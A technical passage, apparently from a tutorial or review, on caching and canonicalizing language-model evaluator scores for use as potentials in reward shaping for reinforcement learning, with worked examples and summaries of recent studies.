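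To correct reported gains, Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used for selection. This removed the average bias, though single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A cache can be checked similarly by requesting fresh draws for the highest-scoring states and comparing them with the stored scores. A large drop would show that the highest stored scores are mostly due to luck. Replacing only those entries during training would change the potential, so the comparison is most useful in a trial run, where it can help determine how many draws to average in the real run.

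### Averaging before storing

The table below uses the earlier example of a run with 5,000 distinct states, one second per call and a noise of 0.1. The last column shows the chance of misranking two states whose average scores differ by 0.05.

| What the program stores | Calls | Time | Typical frozen error | Wrong ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw | 5,000 | 83 minutes | 0.1 | 36% |
| Mean of 8 draws | 40,000 | 11 hours | 0.035 | 16% |
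| Mean of 16 draws | 80,000 | 22 hours | 0.025 | 8% |
| Expected score from token probabilities | 5,000 | 83 minutes | Close to 0 | Close to 0% |
| One seeded draw from a deterministic server | 5,000 | About 112 minutes | 0.1 | 36% |

Averaging is the simplest remedy and works with any evaluator. When the agent first reaches a state, the program calls the evaluator several times, averages the answers and stores the result. It must finish averaging before it first uses the score, because updating a stored average during training changes the potential. If some answers are far from the rest, the median is safer than the mean.

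With a cache, the program can average several draws per state and still make fewer model calls than per-visit reuse. In the same run, per-visit reuse needed 1,000,000 calls, enough for the cache to average 200 draws for every state. This advantage disappears when states rarely recur. If nearly every one of a million visits reaches a new state, averaging 8 draws per state takes nearly 8 million calls.

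The first few draws also help the most. Going from 1 draw to 8 lowers the ranking error rate by about 20 percentage points for 7 extra calls per state, while the next 8 calls lower it by only 8 points. If calls are expensive, a better prompt or a stronger evaluator may help more than a sixteenth draw, since either could also improve μ(s).

### Reading the score from token probabilities

A language model produces text in pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one. If the prompt asks for a single digit from 0 to 9, to be read as tenths, the program can multiply each possible score by its probability and add up the results.

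Suppose the model gives probability 0.2 to the digit 5, 0.5 to the digit 6 and 0.3 to the digit 7. The expected score is

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.61.

A single sampled answer would be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so the program would have to average 49 answers to reduce the error to 0.01. Reading the probabilities gives the average in one call. If the model puts some probability on tokens that aren't digits, the program should drop those tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

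The method requires a server that returns the probabilities of all the plausible digits, and some hosted services return only a few or none. It also works less well if the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the probabilities then depend on that reasoning, and different reasoning may lead to a different expected score. The program would then still have to average over several calls, and the developer has to decide whether the reasoning improves the scores enough to justify the extra calls.

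The probabilities themselves can change when the same prompt is run again. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four models on several types of processor and compared the token probabilities from repeated runs of the same prompt. The variation was significant for probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and much smaller near 0 or 1. An uncertain evaluator spreads its probability over several digits, which puts the digits' probabilities in the range where variation is largest. The program should therefore store the expected score like any other, rather than recompute it and expect the same value.

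### Deterministic serving

The cache is still needed at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token, because its answers still vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces most of this variation to how servers group requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch affects the order of the additions. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different probabilities depending on how busy the server is. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can decide which one the model picks.

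The AI company's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

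A single-number answer has fewer places to diverge than a long text. Hu and Tang's experiments fit this pattern. The model in their main study also always picked the most probable token. Between runs, up to 9.8% of results changed on math word problems, where it wrote out a solution, but at most 1.5% changed on tasks where it only named a category. An evaluator that reasons at length before scoring is likely to vary more than one that answers at once.

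Fixing the order of the additions makes the server slower. In a Thinking Machines Lab test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds on an ordinary server, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds on an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for a later version built into SGLang, an open-source program for serving language models. In 50 trials per test prompt, the ordinary server produced up to 18 different outputs, while the deterministic one produced only one. At release, the feature did not yet support mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

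Determinism removes the variation between calls, but it doesn't make the answer more accurate. SGLang can also fix the random seed for each request, so the same prompt gives the same sampled answer even above temperature zero. That answer is still one draw with the usual error, so two neighboring states would be misranked as often as with a cache of single draws.

Temperature zero removes the sampling error but introduces another, because the model returns its most likely score instead of its expected score. For the state above, whose expected score is 0.61, it would return 0.6. It would also return 0.6 for a state where it gives probability 0.55 to the digit 6 and 0.45 to the digit 7, although the expected score there is 0.645. The two states would then have the same potential, and repeated calls would not separate them.

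A deterministic server is still useful alongside a cache because it lets the program rebuild exactly the same table if it loses the original, and lets other researchers reproduce the run. This works only while the model, software and hardware stay the same. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different processor or software version may give different results. Storing the table takes far fewer resources, and the saved scores stay the same even if the model, software or hardware changes.

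### Fitting a potential to comparisons

Instead of asking for a score, a program can ask the evaluator which of two states is closer to the goal, then fit a function to many such answers. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(b preferred to a) = 1 / (1 + exp(Φ(a) − Φ(b))).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the answers as well as possible. If the evaluator prefers b in a fraction p of its answers, the best-fitting score gap for that pair alone is ln(p/(1 − p)). This is about 2.2 when the evaluator chooses b 90% of the time, about 0.4 at 60% and zero at 50%. The scores can then be rescaled to any range.

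*Navigating Noisy Feedback* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds on this property. When a language model gives contradictory answers about two states, their scores move closer together and the reward for moving between them shrinks toward zero. A single frozen draw lacks this safeguard and can put a large gap between the scores of two states the model can't distinguish.

Their grid-world tests also suggest that fitting corrects some errors. In the simplest grid, the language model Mixtral ranked 76% of state pairs correctly, and the function fitted to its answers ranked 89%. In a grid with one locked door, the figures were 65% and 74%. The function must give similar states similar scores, so many correct answers can outweigh a few wrong ones about similar states.

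Asking each question several times helped further. Lin and colleagues took correct rankings, reversed some at random to leave 60% accuracy, and simulated asking each question up to ten times. With one answer per pair the agent learned nothing, and with ten it came close to the optimal return. Because the simulated errors were independent, the majority of ten answers is right 63% of the time, tied 20% and wrong 17%. But a real model that misunderstands a situation is likely to give the same wrong answer all ten times. In a more realistic test, five answers per pair from Mixtral still gave faster learning and higher rewards than a single answer.

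The method of Lin and colleagues is not strictly potential-based shaping. Their agent's reward is the difference between successive scores, without γ, so the terms don't cancel for a learner that discounts. They also used this reward in place of the task's reward instead of adding it. Their results are therefore evidence about fitting scores to noisy answers, but provide little evidence about how quickly a shaped agent learns.

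Müller and Kudenko tested the full combination in 2026, training their image-scoring network on comparisons made by small vision-language models with 8 and 16 billion parameters. They used seven robot-arm tasks, four at a table and three in a simulated kitchen. To measure how good the models' answers were, they had the models compare 100 images per task in every combination. Always choosing the same position would be right 49.5% of the time.

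| Task | Correct comparisons | Learning with the fitted potential |
|---|---|---|
| Open microwave | 75.3% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
| Turn on burner | 70.2% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
| Flip light switch | 60.4% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
| Press button | 59.4% | Faster than with a hand-designed reward |
| Open window | 54.7% | Faster than with the sparse reward |
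| Open door | 48.5% | Slightly better than with the sparse reward |
| Open drawer | 47.7% | Slightly better than with the sparse reward |

Accuracy alone does not explain the differences between tasks. The kitchen tasks had some of the best answers, but the agent learned them more slowly and less reliably than the button and window tasks because they are harder to explore. Each method had only five training runs, so small differences are weak evidence.

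In a separate experiment, Müller and Kudenko isolated the effect of accuracy by replacing the model in the door task with a program that took the correct answers and reversed a chosen share of them. They trained 20 agents at each setting. Agents learned faster with more accurate answers, with clear gains from 60% accuracy upward. When most answers were wrong, agents tended to start out worse than with the sparse reward alone, but they eventually learned the task even when every answer was wrong. Wiewiora's equivalence predicts this pattern for a bad potential.

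When Müller and Kudenko added the fitted scores directly to the reward, without potential-based shaping, the agents did about as well on the window and microwave tasks. On the button, burner and light-switch tasks, the scores interfered with learning.

Comparisons can also have systematic errors. On the four table tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Because the program randomized the image order, this bias favored no particular state and mostly pulled the scores closer together. If the order had been fixed, averaging repeated answers to the same question would not have removed the bias.

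Fitting also takes fewer model calls when states rarely recur. Müller and Kudenko requested 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps, or at most 5,000 in a run of a million steps, while scoring every new image could have taken nearly a million calls. Doubling the number of comparisons made little difference, but five per round gave the worst results on all four table tasks. They retrained the network throughout each run and recomputed the stored rewards each time, so the potential kept changing. A developer could get a fixed potential by collecting the comparisons first and freezing the network before training the agent.

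A smooth function helps with rankings because neighboring states have similar errors, which largely cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.9, the chance of misranking two neighbors would fall from 36% to 13%, the same as with the mean of 10 independent draws. But smoothing can also hide real differences. Two images may look nearly identical even though the robot has grasped the handle in only one of them, and a network that gives them similar scores removes the guidance just when the agent most needs it.

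### Offset and scale

Even a perfectly accurate potential can fail to help if its overall level doesn't suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko showed this in 2025 on a 25-by-25 grid, using the true optimal values as the potential. With that potential, the best action in any state earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not learned the task after 100,000 steps.

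If the agent's estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent keeps switching to actions it has tried less often. If they start at −1, almost any action turns out better than expected, so the agent repeats whichever it tried first. Both starting values spoil the guidance even when the differences between states are correct.

An evaluator's scores can cause a similar problem if they all lie in a narrow, high range. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent moves from a state scored 0.6 to a better one scored 0.65. The shaping term is 0.9 × 0.65 − 0.6 = −0.015, so the agent loses reward for making progress. When the potential is positive, the shaping term is positive only if the score rises by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ. At a score of 0.6, this threshold is 0.067 for γ = 0.9 and 0.006 for γ = 0.99.

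Subtracting 0.6 from every non-final score makes the same move go from 0 to 0.05, which earns 0.045. The developer has to choose the constant before training and keep the potential of final states at zero. Subtracting too much causes the opposite problem, because a negative potential rewards the agent for standing still. At a potential of −0.4, staying put earns 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.4 = 0.04 per step.

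Müller and Kudenko give a formula for the shift. If most moves earn a reward r and the Q-values start near Q₀, the shift should add b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r to the reward for each ordinary move. Adding −b/(1 − γ) to every non-final potential does this. If rewards are sparse and the Q-values start near zero, b is about zero and no shift is needed.

In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, every step gives a reward of −1, so b is about 1. At γ = 0.99 this lowers the potentials by 100. Of the shifts tested, only b = 0 and b = 1 let the agent solve the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. With b = 1, the last move of an episode earns about 100 in shaping wherever the episode ends. In a grid world with the same reward per step, some agents got stuck returning to the square where the time limit had cut off an earlier episode.

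If the developer halves all the scores, the true gaps and the frozen errors both shrink by half, so the table misranks neighboring states as often as before. But the errors become smaller relative to the task's reward. An overestimate of 0.3 becomes 0.15, which falls below 0.05 after 11 updates instead of 18. The guidance also weakens by half, so a small scale suits an evaluator the developer has reason to distrust.

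The scale also has an upper limit, because the potential must stay below the goal reward. Within that limit, Müller and Kudenko recommend making the potential grow exponentially with the score, and they used a base of 32 in their experiments. The smallest score increase that earns a positive shaping term is then the same at every starting score, about 0.03 for base 32 and γ = 0.9.

An exponential potential amplifies errors in high scores. If the potential is 32^(score − 1), an error of 0.1 in the score changes the potential by about 0.01 near the bottom of the range but by about 0.3 near the top. The highest scores are also the most likely to be inflated, so a developer who uses an exponential potential has more reason to average several draws before caching a score.

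## Deciding which states share a stored score

The lookup procedure left `make_key` undefined and treated every state as having its own cache key. The developer has to decide which descriptions count as the same state, and can make two kinds of error. Splitting gives equivalent states different cache keys, for example because two descriptions list the door and window in different orders. Merging gives different states the same cache key, for example because the description omits whether the door is locked.

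### Why neither mistake changes the optimal policies

Write k(s) for the cache key of state s, and T[k] for the score stored under cache key k. For every state that doesn't end the episode, the potential is

Φ(s) = T[k(s)].

If k is a fixed function, state s has the same cache key at every visit, and so the same stored score. Φ therefore gives each state one number, which is all the 1999 theorem requires. The theorem doesn't restrict how the scores of different states relate, so different states may share a score and equivalent states may have different scores. A final state can share a cache key with an ordinary state and still have a potential of zero, because the program checks for final states first.

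The most extreme form of merging gives every state the same cache key and so the same score, say 0.5. At γ = 0.99, each move before the last then gets a shaping reward of 0.99 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.005, and the last move gets −0.5. The discounted rewards sum to −0.5 for every episode, whatever its length. This shaping gives no guidance, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

Both mistakes do affect learning. Splitting wastes calls because the program scores the same situation several times. It also lets noise give equivalent states different scores. With the noise from the earlier example, those scores typically differ by about 0.14, nearly three times the 0.05 that a real step toward the goal was worth.

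Merging states makes the potential coarser and can make it misleading. Suppose the agent must fetch a door key and carry it to a door, and the cache key records only the agent's position. The program scores most squares before the agent has the door key, so it might store 0.3 for the square beside the door key and 0.1 for the square beside the door. After picking up the door key, the agent should walk to the door, but the stored score drops from 0.3 to 0.1 along the way, so shaping penalizes the walk by about 0.2. A developer who is unsure whether a detail matters should usually include it in the cache key, as long as the number of extra model calls is manageable.

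### When one visit produces two cache keys

The proof fails if k is not a function of the state. The program may then compute one cache key when the agent enters a state and another when it leaves, find two different scores, and leave a residual. Four causes are common:

- The description includes the time, and the program reads the clock at each lookup. A step counter that belongs to the state is safer, because it has the same value at both lookups, although it splits states.
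- The program lists objects in whatever order the simulator returns them, and the order changes between the two lookups.
- The description includes the previous action, which differs between arrival and departure if the program updates that field in between.
- A captioning model describes the state again at each lookup and words it differently.

Hounwanou and colleagues avoid the last problem by assuming that their captioner is deterministic. They call the extension to random captioners straightforward, which is true only if the program saves each caption. Otherwise, two captions of the same room would lead to two scores, even with a perfect cache.

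The simplest protection is to compute the cache key once, when the agent enters a state, and keep it with the state until the agent leaves. A changing timestamp or caption can then only split one state across several keys. To avoid this splitting too, the program should build the key from the simulator's variables where it can, rather than from generated text.

### Building the cache key

Canonicalization rewrites equivalent descriptions into one standard form. The steps are:

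1. Choose the fields that matter for progress, and drop the rest.
2. Sort collections whose order has no meaning, such as a list of objects in a room.
3. Round continuous values to a fixed precision.
4. Apply known symmetries. The program writes out every equivalent version of the state, such as its mirror image, and keeps the one that comes first alphabetically.
5. Serialize the result, which means writing it as one string with named fields and separators, and hash the string.

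For example, two rooms of 3 by 3 squares are side by side, with a locked door between their middle rows. The goal is in the middle row of the right room, against the far wall. A door key lies in the top-left or bottom-left corner of the left room. The agent picks up the door key by stepping on it and opens the door by walking into it with the door key.

Before the agent has the door key, it can be on any of 8 squares for each of the two corners, which makes 16 states. With the door key and a locked door, it can be on 9 squares. Once the door is open, it can be on any of the 18 squares in the rooms or doorway, not counting the goal. That makes 43 non-final states.

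The raw description contains more detail, such as "Step 17. Objects: red key at (1,3), locked door at (4,2). Agent at (3,3)." If the step counter runs from 0 to 99, the key has one of six colors, and the two objects can appear in either order, there are up to 43 × 100 × 6 × 2 = 51,600 descriptions.

| After this step | Distinct descriptions |
|---|---|
| None (raw text) | Up to 51,600 |
| Drop the step counter | 516 |
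| Drop the color | 86 |
| Sort the objects | 43 |
| Round positions (already whole numbers) | 43 |
| Treat top-to-bottom mirror images as one state | 26 |

The mirror image of the description above has the door key at (1,1) and the agent at (3,1). Both descriptions produce the string `agent=3,1;door=locked;key=1,1`. At one second per call, scoring all 26 canonical states takes 26 seconds, while scoring every raw description would take more than 14 hours.

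Each of these choices depends on the task. Color can be ignored because there is only one door key, but if there were two of different colors, it could determine which one opens the door. The mirror symmetry holds because the door and the goal are both in the middle row, and moving the goal to a corner would break it. Dropping the step counter merges states with different amounts of time left, which have different values when there is a time limit. This makes the potential slightly less accurate but avoids a hundredfold increase in cache keys.

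Rounding needs the most care. If a robot's hand moves through a cube one meter wide, rounding its position to the nearest 1 centimeter gives a million cells, and rounding to the nearest 5 gives 8,000. But if the hand moves 1 centimeter per step, about four moves in five stay within the same 5-centimeter cell. At a score of 0.6 and γ = 0.99, each of those moves gets a shaping reward of −0.006, and all the reward for progress comes on the move that crosses into the next cell.

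Some details of the code can accidentally split states that should share a score or merge states that should not. Rounding −0.04 to one decimal place gives −0.0 in many languages, which prints differently from 0.0. Rounding and mirroring can also change the order of a sorted list, so the program should sort again before it serializes. Without separators, the coordinates 1 and 11 produce the same string as 11 and 1. Python's built-in `hash` function normally gives different values for the same string in different runs, so a table saved to disk needs a stable hash such as SHA-256. The string also needs identifiers for the model and the prompt, so that the program doesn't reuse old scores after either one changes.

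### How wording and format change the scores

Recent studies of language models as judges suggest that they often give equivalent descriptions different scores, so splitting can do harm. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 models on 880 items. Each model judged every item twice under each of two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words. Disagreement between the two answers to the same wording shows how much a model varies by itself, and any further disagreement between the wordings is due to the rewording.

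Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 resembles scoring a state. On that task, rewording the prompt reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points beyond the ordinary variation between repeats of the same prompt. The reductions were smaller when the models chose between two labels: 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, and 3.4 to 4.5 points for picking the better of two texts. One small Llama model gave the same rating every time the prompt was repeated, but only 67% of the time when it was reworded. Among newer models, agreement fell from 92% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 90% to 84% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. If a program rescales such ratings to run from 0 to 1, any two ratings that disagree differ by at least 0.25.

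In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave five models five versions of each instruction at a temperature close to zero. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Repeating an identical prompt gave 0.89. Average agreement across the five versions ranged from 0.26 to 0.69, depending on the task. People who rated answers under the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

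Sampling can lower agreement as much as rewording does. When Subasic and colleagues repeated identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7, agreement fell to 0.39, about the same as the average for reworded prompts at near-zero temperature. Averaging more draws from one prompt reduces the sampling noise but not the effect of that prompt's wording.

A program can reduce that effect by averaging scores from several wordings before it stores one. On three datasets with human ratings, the average over five wordings correlated with those ratings at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default wording alone. Subasic and colleagues got better results by using only answers that more than half the wordings agreed on, but that rule alone isn't enough for a cache, which needs a score for every state. They note that some of the gain may come from asking five times rather than from varying the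 words.

Formatting matters too. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes earlier work in which changes to spacing, separators and capitalization moved some models' accuracy by up to 76 points. It also describes a comparison of plain text, markdown, JSON and YAML on two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which no format was best everywhere. More capable models were less sensitive to format, but it still affected them.

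*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared five prompt formats on four models, with 140,000 outputs, and found that sensitivity to format differed sharply between models. According to the literature review in *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025), even the order of the examples in a prompt can change accuracy a lot, and the best order for one model often doesn't suit another. A developer who switches evaluators should therefore retest the description format.

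This evidence is indirect. Both judge studies reworded the instruction and kept the item the same, whereas splitting usually involves one instruction and two descriptions of the same state. The format studies measured accuracy on questions, not scores for states. But they give little reason to expect "red key, locked door" and "locked door, red key" to always receive the same score.

### Scoring the canonical text

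When several descriptions share a cache key, the program can send the evaluator either the canonical text or the description the agent encountered first. Both choices preserve the optimal policies, but the canonical text is usually better.

Scoring canonical text keeps the stored score from depending on the agent's path. If the program scores the first description instead, the door key's color or the step count can influence a score that the program will reuse for every other color and step. Canonical text leaves these details out. It also makes merging states less harmful. If the cache key omits whether the agent has the door key, the first description will usually say that the agent doesn't have it, and the evaluator will score that case. The canonical text doesn't mention the door key, so the evaluator is more likely to give a score somewhere between the two cases.

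A uniform format also helps when comparing neighboring states. If a format raises every score by 0.1, the difference between two neighbors is unaffected when both use that format, but the 0.1 appears as false progress when only one does.

A string such as `agent=3,1;door=locked;key=1,1` may be harder for a model to score than a sentence, so the program can put the canonical values into a fixed template: "The agent is in the left room, beside the wall. The door is locked. The key is in the top-left corner." It should store this text with the score, because nobody can recover the text from the hash, and the developer will need it to inspect odd scores or to score the same states again.

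### Similarity-based caches

The action-suggestion cache of Shihab and colleagues can reuse an entry for a new state that is only similar to the stored one. A neural network turns each state description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the program finds the closest stored embedding. If the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, exceeds a threshold, the program reuses the stored suggestions. The threshold starts at 0.8 and can move between 0.5 and 0.99 during training.

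A lookup takes about 19 milliseconds when it finds a match and about 349 when it has to call the model. With the hit rates of around 80% described earlier, the agents kept 96% to 98% of the performance they had without a cache.

In one of the paper's example pairs, two descriptions of a kitchen with a clean apple, one with "the counter" and the other with "a countertop", have a similarity of 0.98, so they match. In another, "You are facing a closed safe. You are holding a key" and "You are facing a closed safe. You are not holding anything" have a similarity of 0.65. They don't match at the starting threshold of 0.8, but they would at the permitted minimum of 0.5, and the cache would then merge two states that differ in the one fact that matters, whether the agent is holding the key.

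The rule for adjusting the threshold could make this more likely. It lowers the threshold when the learner's prediction errors are large, in order to make matches stricter. But a lower threshold makes matches looser, so the rule appears to have the opposite effect.

A state's score can change as the cache fills, even if no stored entry changes, because a new entry can become the closest one. This is a more serious problem for potentials than merging, which alone would not affect the optimal policies. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the cache contains state Y with a score of 0.4. The agent enters state X, which has a similarity of 0.85 to Y, so the program uses 0.4 and stores nothing new. The agent then moves to state Z, which has a similarity of only 0.75 to Y, so the program calls the evaluator and stores 0.7 for Z. If X has a similarity of 0.9 to Z, its closest entry is now Z, and its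 score has changed from 0.4 to 0.7.

This can happen within a single move. Many programs compute `gamma * potential(next_state) - potential(state)`, which looks up the next state first. At γ = 0.99, the move from X to Z should earn 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.293. But looking up Z puts its score in the cache, and the program then uses that score for X, so the move earns 0.99 × 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.007. X scored 0.4 when the agent entered it and 0.7 when the agent left, so the agent lost the whole reward for its progress.

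If the cache only added entries, these changes would stop once it stopped adding them. In Shihab and colleagues' cache, the program also deletes entries, refreshes old ones and moves the threshold, so the changes could continue throughout training.

A program can use similarity safely in two ways. It can save the borrowed score under X's exact cache key at the first lookup and check for exact matches before similar ones, so that X keeps its 0.4 permanently. Alternatively, the developer can score a set of reference states before training and then freeze the set, the embedding network and the threshold. The closest reference state is then a fixed function of the state, and the only remaining effect is that different states can share a score.

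Even then, a high similarity does not guarantee similar scores. Subasic and colleagues compared instructions with similarities of 0.92 to 0.95. Agreement between the resulting judgments ranged from 0 to 0.7, and more similar instructions did not produce more consistent judgments. They compared instructions rather than states, but adding a single word such as "not" to a state description can also change the correct score greatly while barely changing the embedding.

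### Partial observation and history keys

Sometimes the program can't read the full state. An agent with a camera may see the same corridor before and after someone unlocks a door at the far end. If the program makes the cache key from the camera image, both situations share a score. This makes the potential coarser, but the shaping terms still cancel if the program uses the same image when the agent arrives at a state and when it leaves.

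The shaping rewards cancel both for policies that use only the current image and for policies that use the full history, so shaping doesn't change which policy is best within either group.

To separate the two situations, the program can make the cache key from every observation and action since the start of the episode. This history is then the state, and each history has one stored score. This requires many more cache keys. Even in the grid world with 26 canonical states, four actions allow up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, different histories after ten moves. For an agent that learns only from its current observation, the same move will also earn different shaping rewards depending on how the agent got there.

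Kumar, Kataria and colleagues (2026) built TVCACHE, an exact-match cache of this kind that stores tool results instead of potentials. They train language models to use tools such as a command line, and many training attempts repeat the same slow commands. A command's result can depend on the commands before it. If an agent prints a file, edits it and prints it again, a cache that looks only at the command would return the old contents the second time. TVCACHE therefore stores the calls for each task as a tree and reuses a result only if all the earlier calls in the attempt match too.

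Hit rates averaged 14% to 25% for command-line work, 33% for database queries and 64% for questions about videos. The median time per command-line call fell by a factor of 3.4 to 6.9, but most of that gain came from preparing the isolated environments in advance, not from reusing results. The models' rewards during training stayed close to those without the cache.

The video task has examples of both splitting and merging. Tools that take a free-text question had the lowest hit rates, because the same request appeared in different wordings. A tool that takes two segment numbers had more hits, but the same numbers refer to different footage in another video, so a cache keyed only on the call would return captions for the wrong video. Merging like this makes a tool result wrong, whereas with potentials it only makes the guidance worse.

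Kumar and colleagues also show how to shorten a history without losing accuracy. If a call doesn't change the environment, removing it from the history leaves the resulting state the same, so later calls return the same results. In the video task, only loading and preprocessing a video change the environment, so attempts that make the other calls in a different order can share results. The proof assumes that developers have correctly marked which tools change the environment, and TVCACHE treats every tool as changing it by default.

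The same idea works for potentials, but an action such as looking around a corner gives the agent new information while leaving the environment unchanged. The program should keep such an action in the cache key if the evaluator is supposed to score what the agent knows, but can drop it if the evaluator scores only the environment.

### Subgoals in the prompt

With subgoals, the cache key must contain both the environment's state s and the subgoal g. Even so, the scores don't cancel in the algorithm of Hounwanou and colleagues, which switches subgoals too late, as described earlier. For the move from s_t to s_{t+1}, it uses the old subgoal g_t for both scores:

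γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_t) − Φ(s_t, g_t).

After the switch to the next subgoal, g_{t+1}, the following move earns

γΦ(s_{t+2}, g_{t+1}) − Φ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}).

After discounting, state s_{t+1} contributes +γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}, g_t) from the first move and −γ^(t+1) Φ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) from the second. At each switch, the amount left over is

γ^(t+1) [Φ(s_{t+1}, g_t) − Φ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1})].

Replacing the plan has the same effect, since the algorithm does this after computing the shaping term as well.

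The paper's Proposition 4.1 goes further than this allows, stating that every optimal policy of the shaped task is also optimal for the original task under any rule that chooses subgoals from the current state and subgoal. The proof applies the 1999 theorem to pairs (s, g). The theorem then requires the potential of the next pair, (s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}), but the paper's shaping term uses the potential of (s_{t+1}, g_t).

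A small example shows that the best policy can change. Suppose the door is already open, but the planner has mistakenly made "pick up the key" the first subgoal. The agent can go straight to the goal in two moves, or fetch the key in two moves and then reach the goal in two more. Let γ = 0.9 and the goal reward be 1. When the agent picks up the key, it enters a state that scores 1.0 for the old subgoal and 0.2 for the new one, "go to the goal".

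| | Go straight to the goal | Fetch the door key first |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted goal reward | 0.9 | 0.9³ = 0.729 |
| Left over at the switch | 0 | 0.9² × 0.8 = 0.648 |
| Total, before subtracting the same starting score | 0.9 | 1.377 |

The published shaping term makes the pointless detour the better policy. The proposition was supposed to rule out this kind of damage from a bad suggestion.

The training runs had shaping turned off, and in all three runs with a planner, the agent never switched to a new subgoal by completing the previous one. This was because the planner wrote subgoals such as "Turn left to face east again", which never matched the phrases in the completion check.

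The corrected shaping term uses the new subgoal on arrival:

γΦ(s_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t, g_t).

Every intermediate pair now appears once with each sign and the same score, so the sum is γ^T Φ(s_T, g_T) − Φ(s_0, g_0), with the first term equal to zero when the episode ends. In the example, the straight route is again better, by 0.9 to 0.729. In code, this becomes:

```
next_state, reward, final = environment.step(action)
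next_subgoal = choose_subgoal(next_state, subgoal)
score_next = potential((next_state, next_subgoal), final)
shaped_reward = reward + gamma * score_next - score_here
score_here = score_next
subgoal = next_subgoal
```

The second-to-last line reuses the score from arriving at a state when the program leaves it. This would remove the leftover amount even if the program chose the subgoal too late. But the potential would then depend on the previous subgoal as well as the current one, and a program that recomputed both scores from a saved transition would reintroduce the error.

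With this correction, shaping can penalize the agent for completing a subgoal, which is likely to slow learning even though the optimal policy is unaffected. For example, an agent about to pick up the door key might be in a state that scores 0.9 for that subgoal. Picking up the key moves it to a state that scores 0.2 for the next subgoal, so at γ = 0.99 the shaping reward is 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.9 ≈ −0.70.

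One remedy is to count completed subgoals as progress. If the current subgoal is number k of K, the potential can be

Φ(s, g_k) = (k − 1 + score) / K.

In a plan with three subgoals, the potential then rises from (0 + 0.9)/3 = 0.3 to (1 + 0.2)/3 = 0.4, and completing the first subgoal earns about 0.1. The state now includes k and K as well as the subgoal. If the planner writes a new plan, the program must update all three before it scores the next state.

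Subgoals also need canonical wording, because every rewording requires new scores. Shorter plans reduce the number of model calls. In a test on 20 grid-world tasks, the planner of Hounwanou and colleagues produced an average of 8 subgoals per task, while handwritten plans averaged about 3.6. With 26 canonical states, 8 subgoals require up to 208 scores and 3.6 require about 94.

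## When the scoring model or prompt changes during training

A per-state cache gives exact cancellation because the program never changes an entry, but a long project often gives someone a reason to change one. A better model comes out, or the developer finds that the prompt misleads the evaluator about locked doors and rewrites it. The scores in the table still cancel, since they are only numbers in a file. But they are now stale, meaning that the current evaluator would probably return different ones. This can happen in several ways:

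- The developer switches to a new model.
- A provider changes the model behind a name that the program keeps using.
- Someone edits the prompt, the template for the state text or the code that reads the answer.
- Someone changes the temperature, or how long the model reasons before it answers.
- The program is still refining its entries, for example by averaging in another draw at each visit.

Changing the scoring model or prompt does not alter the optimal policies as long as the program keeps existing cache entries unchanged. Errors arise when the program replaces scores that an agent, a stored transition or a learned value still depends on.

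### Fixed model names and retirement dates

Providers of hosted models offer dated snapshots, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, that refer to one fixed model, and aliases that refer to whichever model the provider currently assigns to them. Google offers Gemini aliases that always point to the latest stable version, so the model can change without any change to the developer's code. A program that fills its cache through such an alias may store two models' scores in one table, with no record of which model produced each score.

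The model behind a deployment can change even if the developer chose a particular one. According to *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a tracking page, Microsoft scheduled automatic upgrades of its standard GPT-4o deployments to begin on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before it retired the model for those deployments.

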